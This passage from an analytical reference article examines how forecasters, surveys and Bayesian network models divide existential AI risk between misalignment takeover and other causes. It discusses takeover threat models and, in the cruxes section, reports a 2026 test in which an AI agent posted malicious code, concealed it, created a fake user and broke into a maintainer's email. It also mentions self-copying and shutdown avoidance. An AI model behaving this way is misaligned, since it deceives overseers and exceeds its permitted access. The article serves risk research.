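| 44% | 68% | 65% | 61% | 72% |

The constant rate is the safer assumption because the fixed one fails once takeover rises above 76%. Under either assumption, the share changes proportionally more than the total. Going from 5% to 44% multiplies the share by about four or five, but the total by only about two.

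Christiano's starting point partly explains this. With a residual risk of 31%, misalignment and the other sources contribute equally to the total risk when the takeover probability is 23.5%, which is almost exactly his estimate. At that point, a small proportional change in misalignment risk has the largest effect on misalignment's share of the total.

Both assumptions leave out the possibility that easy alignment makes the other risks worse. If easy alignment raised the rate of other catastrophes from 31% to a hypothetical 40%, a takeover probability of 5% would give a total risk of 43%, only slightly below Christiano's 46%. Misalignment would account for only 12% of that total.

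Christiano's takeover figure also depends on how people respond. He put the chance of takeover by human-built systems at about 50% if people made no effort to prevent it, compared with 15% given the efforts he expected, though he warned that "no effort" was hard to define. Taken at face value, the two figures mean he expected precautions to remove 70% of the risk. If alignment turned out harder than he thought, the same precautions would presumably remove less. Because a takeover estimate depends on both the difficulty of alignment and the quality of the response, two forecasters can give the same number while disagreeing about both.

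One reader put the chance of disaster at 95% or more if governance proved ineffective. This reader considered the difficulty of alignment nearly settled and changed the total estimate only in response to news about whether society would react in time. Christiano, whose own figure was 50%, thought the gap reflected a real disagreement about how serious the technical problem was.

### Similar takeover risk, very different share

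Another reader replied with a quick forecast of 24% for takeover, almost the same as Christiano's, but only 31% for total risk. Misalignment therefore accounts for 78% of the total, compared with 48% in Christiano's forecast. The reader said most of the difference came from being more sceptical about catastrophes other than takeover, because the world seemed robust and hard to derail.

Unlike Christiano's list, this forecast does have something like an alignment parameter. The reader asked whether people would solve alignment before AI could take over the world, and gave takeover a 40% chance of coming first. Misuse had a 10% chance of being existentially bad. The reader also left a 33% chance that events would not fit any of these categories. The published figures follow if misuse comes first in the sequence:

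takeover = 0.67 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 24%

misuse = 0.67 × 0.10 = 7%

Halving the 40% to 20% lowers this reader's misalignment share from 78% to 64%, and doubling it to 80% raises the share to 88%. The same proportional changes would move Christiano's share much further, because it starts near the middle of the range. Lifland's reviews of Carlsmith's premises implied a share of 75% to 86%, which is close to this reader's 78%.

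The unassigned third could matter more than the alignment parameter. If all of it turned out to be catastrophic, the misalignment share would be 89% with misaligned AI as the cause and 38% with any other cause. Most forecasters don't report how much probability their categories leave out, so their shares look more certain than this one.

### Christiano's warnings in 2026

Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026 and has since given several much more alarming forecasts. In *'Sock puppets'*, the journalist Shivaune Field (2026) reports that he warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) reports that Christiano called the risk over that period "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and that he hoped governments would slow development down.

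A few days later, he told Patel (2026), in an interview published as *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if developers did not slow down. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board.

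Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, quotes a figure of "maybe 20 percent" for the next year. This figure covers any misalignment problem that stops people going about life normally, including collateral damage, so it doesn't contradict the 10%. Wilkins also applies the coin flip to the next year or so, but Wells's longer quotations place it within three years.

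Christiano does not appear to have published a new split for these figures. Replacing the 22% in his 2023 list with 50% would give a misalignment share of 68% with the other risks fixed, or 76% with a constant rate. But the 50% estimate covers three years and assumes maximum speed, while the 2023 list covers the ten years after powerful AI and assumes that people do their best to reduce the risk. His estimates for war, dystopia and the other risks may also have changed.

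The definition may also have changed. In the passage Wells quotes, a takeover means that AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and nobody could stop them. The 2023 definition required that the systems lack human values, but this one doesn't, so an unstoppable AI that cared about people would count as a takeover only under the newer wording.

Two other remarks are more informative about alignment difficulty than the totals. According to *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, Christiano said in September that he expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if people built it without stronger alignment. That puts *c*, the probability of takeover given failure, close to 1, so misalignment risk would be almost proportional to the chance that alignment has not improved enough by the time people build superintelligence. Christiano also said, according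 to Patel's summary of the interview, that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. Several approaches together might do better, unless they all fail for the same reason.

At the lectures, Christiano also told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. This compares AI accidents with all other causes of death, such as cancer and heart disease, so it does not show how the danger from AI divides between accidents and misuse.

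### Asking researchers what would cause the catastrophe

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked researchers to divide the risk among several scenarios, but not to estimate the total. They sent the survey in August 2020 to 135 researchers at organisations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and say how likely it was that each scenario had happened.

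| Scenario | Description |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Influence-seeking | Training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence, and they fail catastrophically once they are capable enough |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence over the future |
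| War | People start a war that would not have been catastrophic without AI |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI in a way that causes a catastrophe outside such a war |
| Other | Anything else |

Clarke and colleagues treat the first three scenarios as the usual worry about misaligned systems taking control. The median respondent gave these three a combined 50%. The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". The medians for the first three add up to only 30% to 37.5%, which shows again why medians are a poor basis for shares. The means were between 15% and 18% for each named scenario, so the first three add up to between 45% and 54%.

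The average was near one half, but respondents disagreed a lot. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

The survey recorded only the division, so it can't show whether two people who both gave misalignment 50% had totals of 2% or 60%.

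Since their first year in the field, 69% of the researchers had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario. Clarke and colleagues point out that this may be because other scenarios now seemed likelier to happen first, not because this one seemed less plausible in itself. When risks compete, a forecaster can lower misalignment's share of the risk without changing their mind about alignment.

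A more recent survey, Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), shows how opinions about alignment relate to one another. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements and gave no probabilities of catastrophe. For example, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, 51% that advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and 35% that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

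Respondents who thought of AI as a tool also tended to think that people could switch it off and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. A multi-premise model would have separate premises for AI having dangerous goals and for people failing to contain it. These answers suggest that people's credences in the two premises are correlated, like those of Carlsmith's reviewers.

Field suspects that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with alignment research. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. The causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

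None of the nine statements is about misuse. Some respondents raised other causes when asked for comments. One wrote that the main misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI, and that the real danger was slow structural harms such as rising inequality. Another was more worried about corporations using AI unethically. The ratings don't measure how common these opinions were.

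### How the wording can settle the share

Someone with no opinion might spread their probability evenly over a survey's options. In the survey by Clarke and colleagues, three of the six options involved misaligned systems, so this respondent would give misalignment 50%, which was also the median answer. If the survey had merged those three options into one, an even spread would give misalignment 25%. The individual answers varied too much for most respondents to have spread their probability evenly, but the list may well have influenced people with so little confidence in their estimates.

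The split also depends on how the options are classified. In the scenario about easy-to-measure goals, every AI might do exactly what its owner asked, in which case the scenario would count as other-source risk. Reclassifying it would lower the average share for misalignment by 15 to 18 points, to between 30% and 36%. Some of the "other" scenarios might also involve misalignment, which would raise that share again. Clarke acknowledges that the scenarios overlap.

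Even the phrase "due to AI" can be read broadly. In a discussion under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a reader asked whether the survey had combined the risk of using AI too much with the risk of using it too little. One of its authors confirmed that it had, because humanity could have avoided either catastrophe by making different decisions about AI. The author agreed that the instructions should have made this clear. Failing to use AI against another danger is not a misalignment problem, so including such cases lowers the misalignment share.

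A survey can also include separate questions about AI in general and about loss of control, as the research group AI Impacts has done with machine learning researchers. The general question, which Kauk also put to language models, doesn't specify a cause. Dividing the answer to the narrower question by the answer to the general one may not give a meaningful share for misalignment, because AI Impacts reports the median estimate of extinction risk as a range from 5% to 10%. If the median were 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI in general, misalignment's share would be 200%.

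This can happen even if no individual is inconsistent, because different people may answer each question. Describing a specific mechanism might also make a catastrophe easier to imagine. Asking each respondent to estimate a total and then divide it among causes would be better, because the parts would have to add up.

Comparing shares across separate surveys is even riskier. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, who had collected published estimates in a database, warned that most are not directly comparable because people define the outcomes differently and attach different caveats. If one forecaster's misalignment risk were divided by another's total, the resulting share would reflect those differences.

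### Naming the most likely cause

In Kauk's study, language models gave a mean risk estimate of 10.2%. Each model also chose the most likely primary cause from four options, listed in random order for each query. Of the answers, 88% named loss of control (which the prompt called "rogue AI"), 10% competitive pressure, 1% organisational failures and almost none malicious use.

These percentages of answers can differ widely from shares of the risk. In Christiano's 2023 list, takeover is the largest category, at 22 percentage points, and the next largest has 15. If a hundred forecasters all held his views, all of them would name takeover as the most likely cause, even though it makes up only 48% of the risk.

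Now suppose they became more optimistic about alignment and lowered their estimate for takeover to 16%, but left their other estimates unchanged. Takeover's share would fall to 40%, but all of them would still name takeover. At 14%, its share would be 37% and none of them would name it. The percentage who name takeover therefore stays the same after a large change in its share, then drops from 100% to zero after a small one.

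The 88% figure limits loss of control's average share of the risk to between 22% and about 94%, a range that includes nearly any misalignment share a reader might have believed beforehand. The largest of four causes must account for at least a quarter of the risk, so the average would be 22% if loss of control had only a quarter in the answers that named it and nothing in the others. The average would be about 94% if loss of control had all of the risk in the answers that named it and almost half in the rest.

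The options also overlap. The prompt's definition of competitive pressure includes companies or armies deploying unsafe AI, or handing control to it, because their rivals might do so first. If a company rushed out a misaligned system and it took over, a model could reasonably choose either the race or the rogue AI as the main driver. The share formulas would count the whole event as misalignment risk. Under the instructions, causes could interact and the models had to choose the most important driver, which meant judging explanation as much as probability.

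Kauk repeated each query five times, and in 72% of the combinations of model and reasoning setting, all the runs named the same cause. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher totals, with the estimate for a typical model rising from 7.0% at the low end of the price range to 13.2% at the high end. The totals aren't split by cause, so they don't show whether the expensive models gave a higher probability to alignment failure in particular or to every cause.

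### What would change forecasters' minds

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked what evidence would change their forecasts. The study ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The "concerned" group had 11 experts on AI risk, whom staff at Open Philanthropy and other people in the effective altruism community had recommended. The "sceptical" group had nine superforecasters and two experts.

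The participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Over the project, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Many participants said that the arguments made during the project were not why their forecasts changed. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap.

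Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question on how much its answer would be expected to move a forecaster and to narrow the gap between the two groups. They compared the first score with that of an oracle that reveals whether AI will cause a catastrophe. At least half of each group had a question that was at least 5% to 10% as informative as the oracle. On the second score, one of the best cruxes would be expected to close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair of forecasters.

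Such a small effect is less surprising given that a consistent forecaster's current estimate is already the probability-weighted average of what they would believe after each possible answer. If both sides give an event the same probability, and that probability is right, the gap between their forecasts stays the same on average, however strongly either side would react to the answer. A crux closes the gap on average only if the two sides also disagree about how likely the event is.

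For example, suppose the concerned group is 90% sure of some dangerous discovery, and would raise its risk estimate from 20% to 21% if it happened and lower it to 11% if it didn't. The sceptics give the discovery a 10% chance, and would move from 0.12% to 0.3% if it happened and to 0.1% if it didn't. If the true chance is 50%, the gap between the groups falls on average from 19.9 points to 15.8. Almost all of that change comes from the concerned group learning that the danger is lower than it thought.

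The concerned group's highest-ranked cruxes tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' tended to be about the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI seeks power in harmful ways. Good news about alignment would therefore mostly reassure the concerned group, and bad news from alignment theory would do little to worry the sceptics.

One strong crux for both groups was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that AI could do things like copy itself autonomously and avoid shutdown. The sceptics generally did not find theoretical arguments persuasive but said they would respond to real demonstrations. The concerned group would worry less if years of further progress produced no such finding.

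Rosenberg and colleagues list four main sources of the long-term disagreement:

- how long it will take for AI to far surpass humans in every relevant domain
- how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would remain difficult even for advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger.

Only the second is close to the alignment-difficulty parameter. The third and fourth affect the chance that an alignment failure ends in catastrophe. This matches the Good Judgment exercise, in which superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about alignment but still reached a lower total. If a sceptic with a total of 0.12% gave alignment a 10% chance of failing and attributed all of the risk to misalignment, becoming certain that alignment would fail would raise their total to only 1.2%, well below the concerned group's 20%.

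The headline question did not divide AI catastrophe by cause, so neither group's forecast shows how much of the risk comes from misalignment. The choice of outcome and deadline also had a large effect on the forecasts. For a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, large falls in population and very low well-being, the medians were 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics. The concerned expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

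The forecasts predate the more dramatic incidents of 2026. According to Forbes Australia, Christiano discussed one at the Hinton Lectures, a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code online. When a human maintainer got in its way, the agent hid what it had done, created a fake user to argue on its behalf and broke into the maintainer's email. This is much closer to the evidence the sceptics asked for than anything available in 2023, although the agent was pursuing an assigned task and did not take lasting control of anything. How much it would change their views depends on whether they see it as a sign of what more capable systems will do or as a fault that developers can fix.

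The institute's more recent work on AI has mostly examined biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree more closely. Those forecasts could supply part of the estimate of risk from sources other than misalignment. No newer panel of forecasters appears to have divided the whole existential risk from AI by cause, so the share that sceptics attribute to misalignment remains unknown. It could be high or low whatever their total is, because a forecaster who thinks takeover very unlikely may think the other causes even less likely.

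## Networks that treat alignment difficulty as a common cause

If alignment is hard, developers will probably deploy more misaligned systems and find them harder to contain. Carlsmith's model reflects this only if the reader remembers to raise the probabilities of several premises together. A Bayesian network builds this connection into the model. It is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second variable's probability depends on the first. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it.

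Results in this section that have no named source are this reference's own calculations.

### How a network works

*Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) describes software that uses language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks. A chapter on the software's design, *AMTAIR*, starts with a textbook example about wet grass. It rains on 20% of days. The sprinkler runs on 40% of dry days and 1% of rainy ones. The grass is wet 99% of the time with both rain and the sprinkler, 90% with the sprinkler alone, 80% with rain alone, and 1% with neither.

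Rain is a common cause here because it affects both the sprinkler and the grass. Multiplying the probability of each combination of rain and sprinkler by the matching chance of wet grass, then adding the results, gives a 45% chance that the grass is wet. (The chapter's table gives 32% for the grass and 45% for the sprinkler, apparently with the two labels swapped.) The same network can also be used to infer causes from effects. If the grass is wet, the chance that it rained rises from 20% to 35%.

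This flexibility requires the modeller to supply many more numbers. A variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities. Meyer's software turned Carlsmith's argument into a network of 23 variables and 29 arrows, but Carlsmith gave only six probabilities, each assuming that the earlier premises were true. He had no reason to estimate how likely disempowerment would be if alignment were easy, but a network needs that figure too. Where a text leaves such gaps, the software is designed to assume as little as possible, which means 50% for a yes-or-no claim with no other information. Some of the numbers in an automatically built network may therefore come from the software rather than from the person whose argument the network represents.

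### A common cause other than difficulty

TD_Pilditch points out that when several steps depend on one variable, assumptions about that variable affect the result more than assumptions about any single step. TD_Pilditch's own network has eleven variables and gives a 1.68% probability of catastrophe from misaligned AGI by 2070, and 6.53% by 2100, without assuming that anyone builds AGI. Its main common cause, whether a viable design for AGI exists, affects whether anyone builds AGI and whether the AGI has misaligned goals, can escape human control, and has enough power to cause a catastrophe.

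TD_Pilditch's network treats misaligned goals and the ability to escape control largely as separate problems, rather than making alignment difficulty their common cause. With its central inputs for 2070, an AGI with a viable design has a 68% chance of being able to escape control, and learning that its goals are misaligned raises this only to 69%. The small increase comes from a second shared cause, how well the people deploying the AGI understand the system they are putting it into.

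As a result, changing the misalignment figure alone has a limited effect. The central inputs give a total of about 1.6%, slightly below the published simulation average. Setting misaligned goals to certain raises the total to 2.3%, and setting escape to certain as well raises it to 3.3%. A reader who thinks hard alignment causes both misaligned goals and escape still has to change the two inputs separately, as in Carlsmith's model.

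The network does allow for people refusing to use an AI that they can see is dangerous, which also matters for Carlsmith's premises. TD_Pilditch gives an 80% chance of an incentive to build and deploy AGI if its dangers are hidden, but only 1% if people can see that it is misaligned and able to escape control. The total would be about 0.2% if the dangers were always visible and about 2.9% if they were always hidden. In this network, the total therefore depends more on whether people can recognise a misaligned AGI than on whether misalignment is likely or certain.

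### MTAIR's map of the arguments

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a much larger attempt to connect the arguments about AI risk. The project expanded Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's earlier diagram of disagreements, and its members later built the simulation of Carlsmith's premises. Its model covers how people might build very advanced AI, how quickly it might improve, whether training might produce systems with their own learned objectives, how safety research might help, and how humanity might lose control. The software accepts probabilities, but the 2022 model mainly shows which questions bear on which others.

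This map has no single variable for alignment difficulty. *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence*, which covers the last part of the map in more detail, gives three conditions for misaligned AI: very advanced AI arrives, nobody has found a way to align it beforehand, and people cannot correct its behaviour as they go. The second condition depends on whether several research programmes succeed. The third depends on whether the AI accepts correction, whether it deceives its developers, and how fast it improves. Making alignment harder in the model would therefore mean adjusting most of these inputs.

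Misaligned AI then contributes to several outcomes. One AI, or a coalition, may gain such an advantage that nobody can stop it. Many AIs may pursue poor substitutes for what people want until civilisation can no longer change course, or they may seek influence and collectively take power. In a fourth outcome, called "Extreme Moloch" in the model, competition between people using AI destroys most of what they value. This outcome does not require technical misalignment, so it belongs to other-source risk.

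The speed of progress is also a common cause in this model. Fast progress leaves less time to correct misaligned systems, gives the leading project a larger advantage, and makes society more likely to depend on AI. Two forecasters who agree about how hard alignment is could therefore expect its failures to have very different consequences if they disagree about speed.

The outcome called "Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI" (high-level machine intelligence) also includes cases where the AI does what the people running the leading project want, and those people use it to seize power and cause an existential catastrophe. Treating the probability of this outcome as misalignment risk would therefore count deliberate misuse as misalignment. As in Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument about misuse, successful alignment makes this route to catastrophe possible.

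The MTAIR team considers its treatment of these outcomes too black-and-white. The model leaves out worlds where some advanced systems are aligned and others are not, as well as the possibility of recovering from a temporary loss of control. The outcomes are also points of no return, after which catastrophe is very likely but not certain, so even a complete set of probabilities would not quite give the probability of catastrophe. When the team described this part of the model, it was still planning how to obtain the probabilities from experts.

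Martin and colleagues later suggested a distribution over degrees of difficulty, which would be simpler. Each level would have its own chance of successful alignment.

### An example with three levels of difficulty

Suppose alignment is easy, medium or hard, and nobody yet knows which. The difficulty affects the chance that developers deploy misaligned AI, the chance that it takes over if they do, and the residual risk *q* from other sources if no takeover occurs. All the inputs below are invented. Residual risk is slightly lower when alignment is harder, on the assumption that people find badly aligned AI less useful for their own plans.

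| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this level | 40% | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Misaligned deployment | 5% | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| Takeover, given misaligned deployment | 10% | 30% | 70% | 49% |
| Residual risk *q* | 6% | 5% | 4% | 5.4% |
| Misalignment risk | 0.5% | 12% | 63% | 17.6% |
| Other-source risk | 6.0% | 4.4% | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| Total risk | 6.5% | 16.4% | 64.5% | 22.0% |
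| Misalignment share | 8% | 73% | 98% | 80% |

Misalignment risk at each level is the chance of misaligned deployment multiplied by the chance of takeover. Weighting the three results by the probability of each level gives

0.4 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 12% + 0.2 × 63% = 17.6%

A modeller who ignored the levels might use averages. The average chance of misaligned deployment is 36%, and the average of the three takeover figures, weighted in the same way, is 30%. Multiplying them gives only 10.8%. With the average residual risk of 5.2%, the misalignment share would be 70% instead of 80%.

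The mistake is in the 30%. That figure is the average chance of takeover over all the worlds that might exist, but the model needs the chance of takeover in worlds where developers have deployed misaligned AI. Such worlds are disproportionately hard. Of the 36 percentage points of misaligned deployment, 2 come from easy worlds, 16 from medium ones and 18 from hard ones. Learning that misaligned deployment has happened therefore raises the chance that alignment is hard from 20% to 50%, just as wet grass raises the chance of rain. The takeover figure has to rise with it:

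(2 × 10% + 16 × 30% + 18 × 70%) / 36 = 49%

Multiplying 36% by 49% gives the correct 17.6%. A chain of premises like Carlsmith's can therefore produce the right total if the forecaster has already allowed for what the earlier failures reveal about alignment. The network makes that step explicit and also shows how the 49% should change if the forecaster becomes more or less optimistic.

A similar mistake can affect the misalignment share. Averaging the shares for the three difficulty levels, weighted by how likely each level is, gives 52%. But this is a share of catastrophes, so each level should be weighted by how many catastrophes it produces. Out of 1,000 worlds, about 220 would end in catastrophe, including 129 of the 200 hard worlds but only 26 of the 400 easy ones. Misalignment accounts for 80% of all catastrophes because it causes nearly all of those in the hard worlds.

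The result depends little on whether residual risk falls or rises with difficulty, because in hard worlds misaligned takeover usually happens before anything else can. Reversing the three figures, so that *q* is 4% in easy worlds and 6% in hard ones, changes the share only from 80% to 82%.

Some people would consider the inputs for easy worlds much too optimistic. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* gives an off-the-cuff estimate of a 10% chance of extinction from misalignment in an easy scenario, and describes this as much lower than the unconditional figure. Replacing the 0.5% misalignment risk in easy worlds with 10% would raise the share within those worlds from 8% to 65%, but the overall share only from 80% to 84%.

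### Changing the weights

In this kind of model, news about alignment changes the probabilities of the three levels, which automatically updates every later figure. The next table changes only these probabilities and keeps the inputs within each level the same.

| Easy, medium, hard | Misaligned deployment | Misalignment risk | Total risk | Misalignment share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 36% | 17.6% | 22.0% | 80% |
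| 70%, 20%, 10% | 20.5% | 9.1% | 14.3% | 63% |
| 11.5%, 88.5%, 0% | 36% | 10.7% | 15.3% | 70% |
| 63.5%, 0%, 36.5% | 36% | 23.3% | 27.6% | 84% |

The second row represents someone who has become more optimistic. Misaligned deployment becomes less likely, and the chance of takeover after it also falls, from 49% to 44%, because the remaining failures are less likely to come from worlds where alignment is hard. Misalignment risk roughly halves and total risk falls by about a third, so misalignment's share of the total falls from 80% to 63%.

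The last two rows have the same 36% chance of misaligned deployment as the first. In one, the forecaster is nearly sure that alignment is moderately difficult, while in the other, the forecaster thinks it is either easy or very hard. Misalignment risk is more than twice as high in the second case, but a single value for *a*, the probability that alignment fails, does not distinguish between the two.

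Evidence that alignment is not extremely hard would lower total risk much more than evidence that it is easy rather than moderately hard. Starting from the first row, moving 10 percentage points of probability from hard worlds to easy ones lowers total risk by 5.8 points, while moving the same amount from medium worlds to easy ones lowers it by 1 point.

The three-level example is still a simplification because it assumes that, within each level, nothing else links misaligned deployment to takeover. Careless developers, weak governments or very fast progress could make both more likely at a given level of difficulty. Adding these as further common causes would require many more estimates, and nobody can check most of them against past events.

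### What current risk models measure

Recent work has made the most progress on misuse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method based on practice in industries such as nuclear power. Modellers choose specific scenarios, break each into measurable parts, and estimate the risk without AI. They then identify evidence such as test scores, ask experts how much AI at each score would change the estimates, and combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. The output might be the probability that cyberattacks cause more than a given amount of damage in a year.

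*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine cyberattack scenarios and represents each as a Bayesian network. Annual damage depends on the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. The team also used language models as simulated experts, which let them cover all nine scenarios.

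AI capability is a common cause in these models because a higher score on cybersecurity tests can change all four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the share of attempts that succeed, and the damage per success. Suppose 1,000 attackers each try ten times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If better AI raised every factor by half, the expected damage would rise about fivefold, to $506 million. Alignment difficulty could play the same role in a model of takeover, but a modeller would need some measure of difficulty to replace the test scores.

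In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI available at the time than without AI, and all four factors contributed. But the estimates were very uncertain. Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The simulated experts were more confident than the human experts and predicted a lower total risk. The gap between the two groups' estimates widened as the test tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions yet.

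They hope that the general method will also work for loss of control, though they have tested it mostly on cyberattacks. Two publications from autumn 2026 describe what is still missing. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts and covers misuse and some kinds of loss of control. Estimating a misalignment share requires assigning probabilities to scenarios and comparing their importance, but the paper finds that research on catastrophic AI risk remains mostly qualitative, with few methods for doing either.

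Jackson and colleagues consider Bayesian networks useful because they show how later steps depend on earlier ones and can incorporate new evidence. However, large networks are hard to compute, and experts struggle to give well-calibrated probabilities for every entry. The methods that work for nuclear reactors also assume that engineers can list in advance most of the ways a system might fail. General-purpose AI can fail in many more ways, and its errors can be hard to detect.

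*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* examines routes to catastrophe without estimating a probability of extinction. Each route needs its own evidence for how a failure would begin, spread, defeat the available safeguards and become permanent. The paper also considers the gap between what AI can do and what people can control, but notes that neither has an agreed unit of measurement, so writing the gap as a subtraction is only shorthand. The same institutions may be needed both to prevent a disaster and to recover from one, so a model that treats prevention and recovery as independent could underestimate the risk.

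### Why the figures do not combine into a share

Carlsmith's estimate of misalignment risk and the cyber models' estimates of misuse risk can't be added to find each one's share of the total, partly because the first is a probability and the others are amounts of money per year. An expected loss of $100 million a year could come from 100 attacks costing $1 million each, or from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a single attack costing $100 billion. Neither description gives the probability that an attack would end humanity's prospects.

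Converting the loss into an existential risk requires another estimate, which can easily affect the result more than all the data behind the original figure. If a cyber model gave a 20% chance of a trillion-dollar attack by 2070, and such an attack had a 10% chance of leading to an existential catastrophe, the existential risk from cyberattacks would be 2%. With Carlsmith's original 5.1% for misalignment and no other sources of risk, misalignment would account for 73% of the total. With the same cyber evidence but a 0.1% chance of escalation, it would account for 99.6%.

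The nine cyber scenarios also exclude biological weapons, war and AI-assisted dictatorship, so they cannot account for all the risk from other sources. They measure how much AI adds to an existing danger, whereas the risk from misaligned AI would be zero without AI. Extinction, collapse and permanent disempowerment can overlap, so adding separate estimates for each could count the same catastrophe twice.

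Even estimates in the same unit might not be comparable. If one came from a chain of premises and the other from past incidents, a share calculated from them would partly reflect the difference in method, just as a share calculated from separate surveys partly reflects their different definitions.

A network with levels of difficulty needs a more specific estimate, the risk of misuse at each level given that no misaligned takeover has occurred. The cyber models estimate what attackers could do with AI at a given test score, but not how this would change if AI became harder to steer. To calculate a share, the same group of forecasters could estimate misaligned deployment, takeover and residual risk for each level, using one deadline and one definition of catastrophe. With three levels, that would take nine conditional probabilities and two weights, since the third weight follows from the others.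 The misuse models could then inform the residual-risk estimates without supplying them directly.
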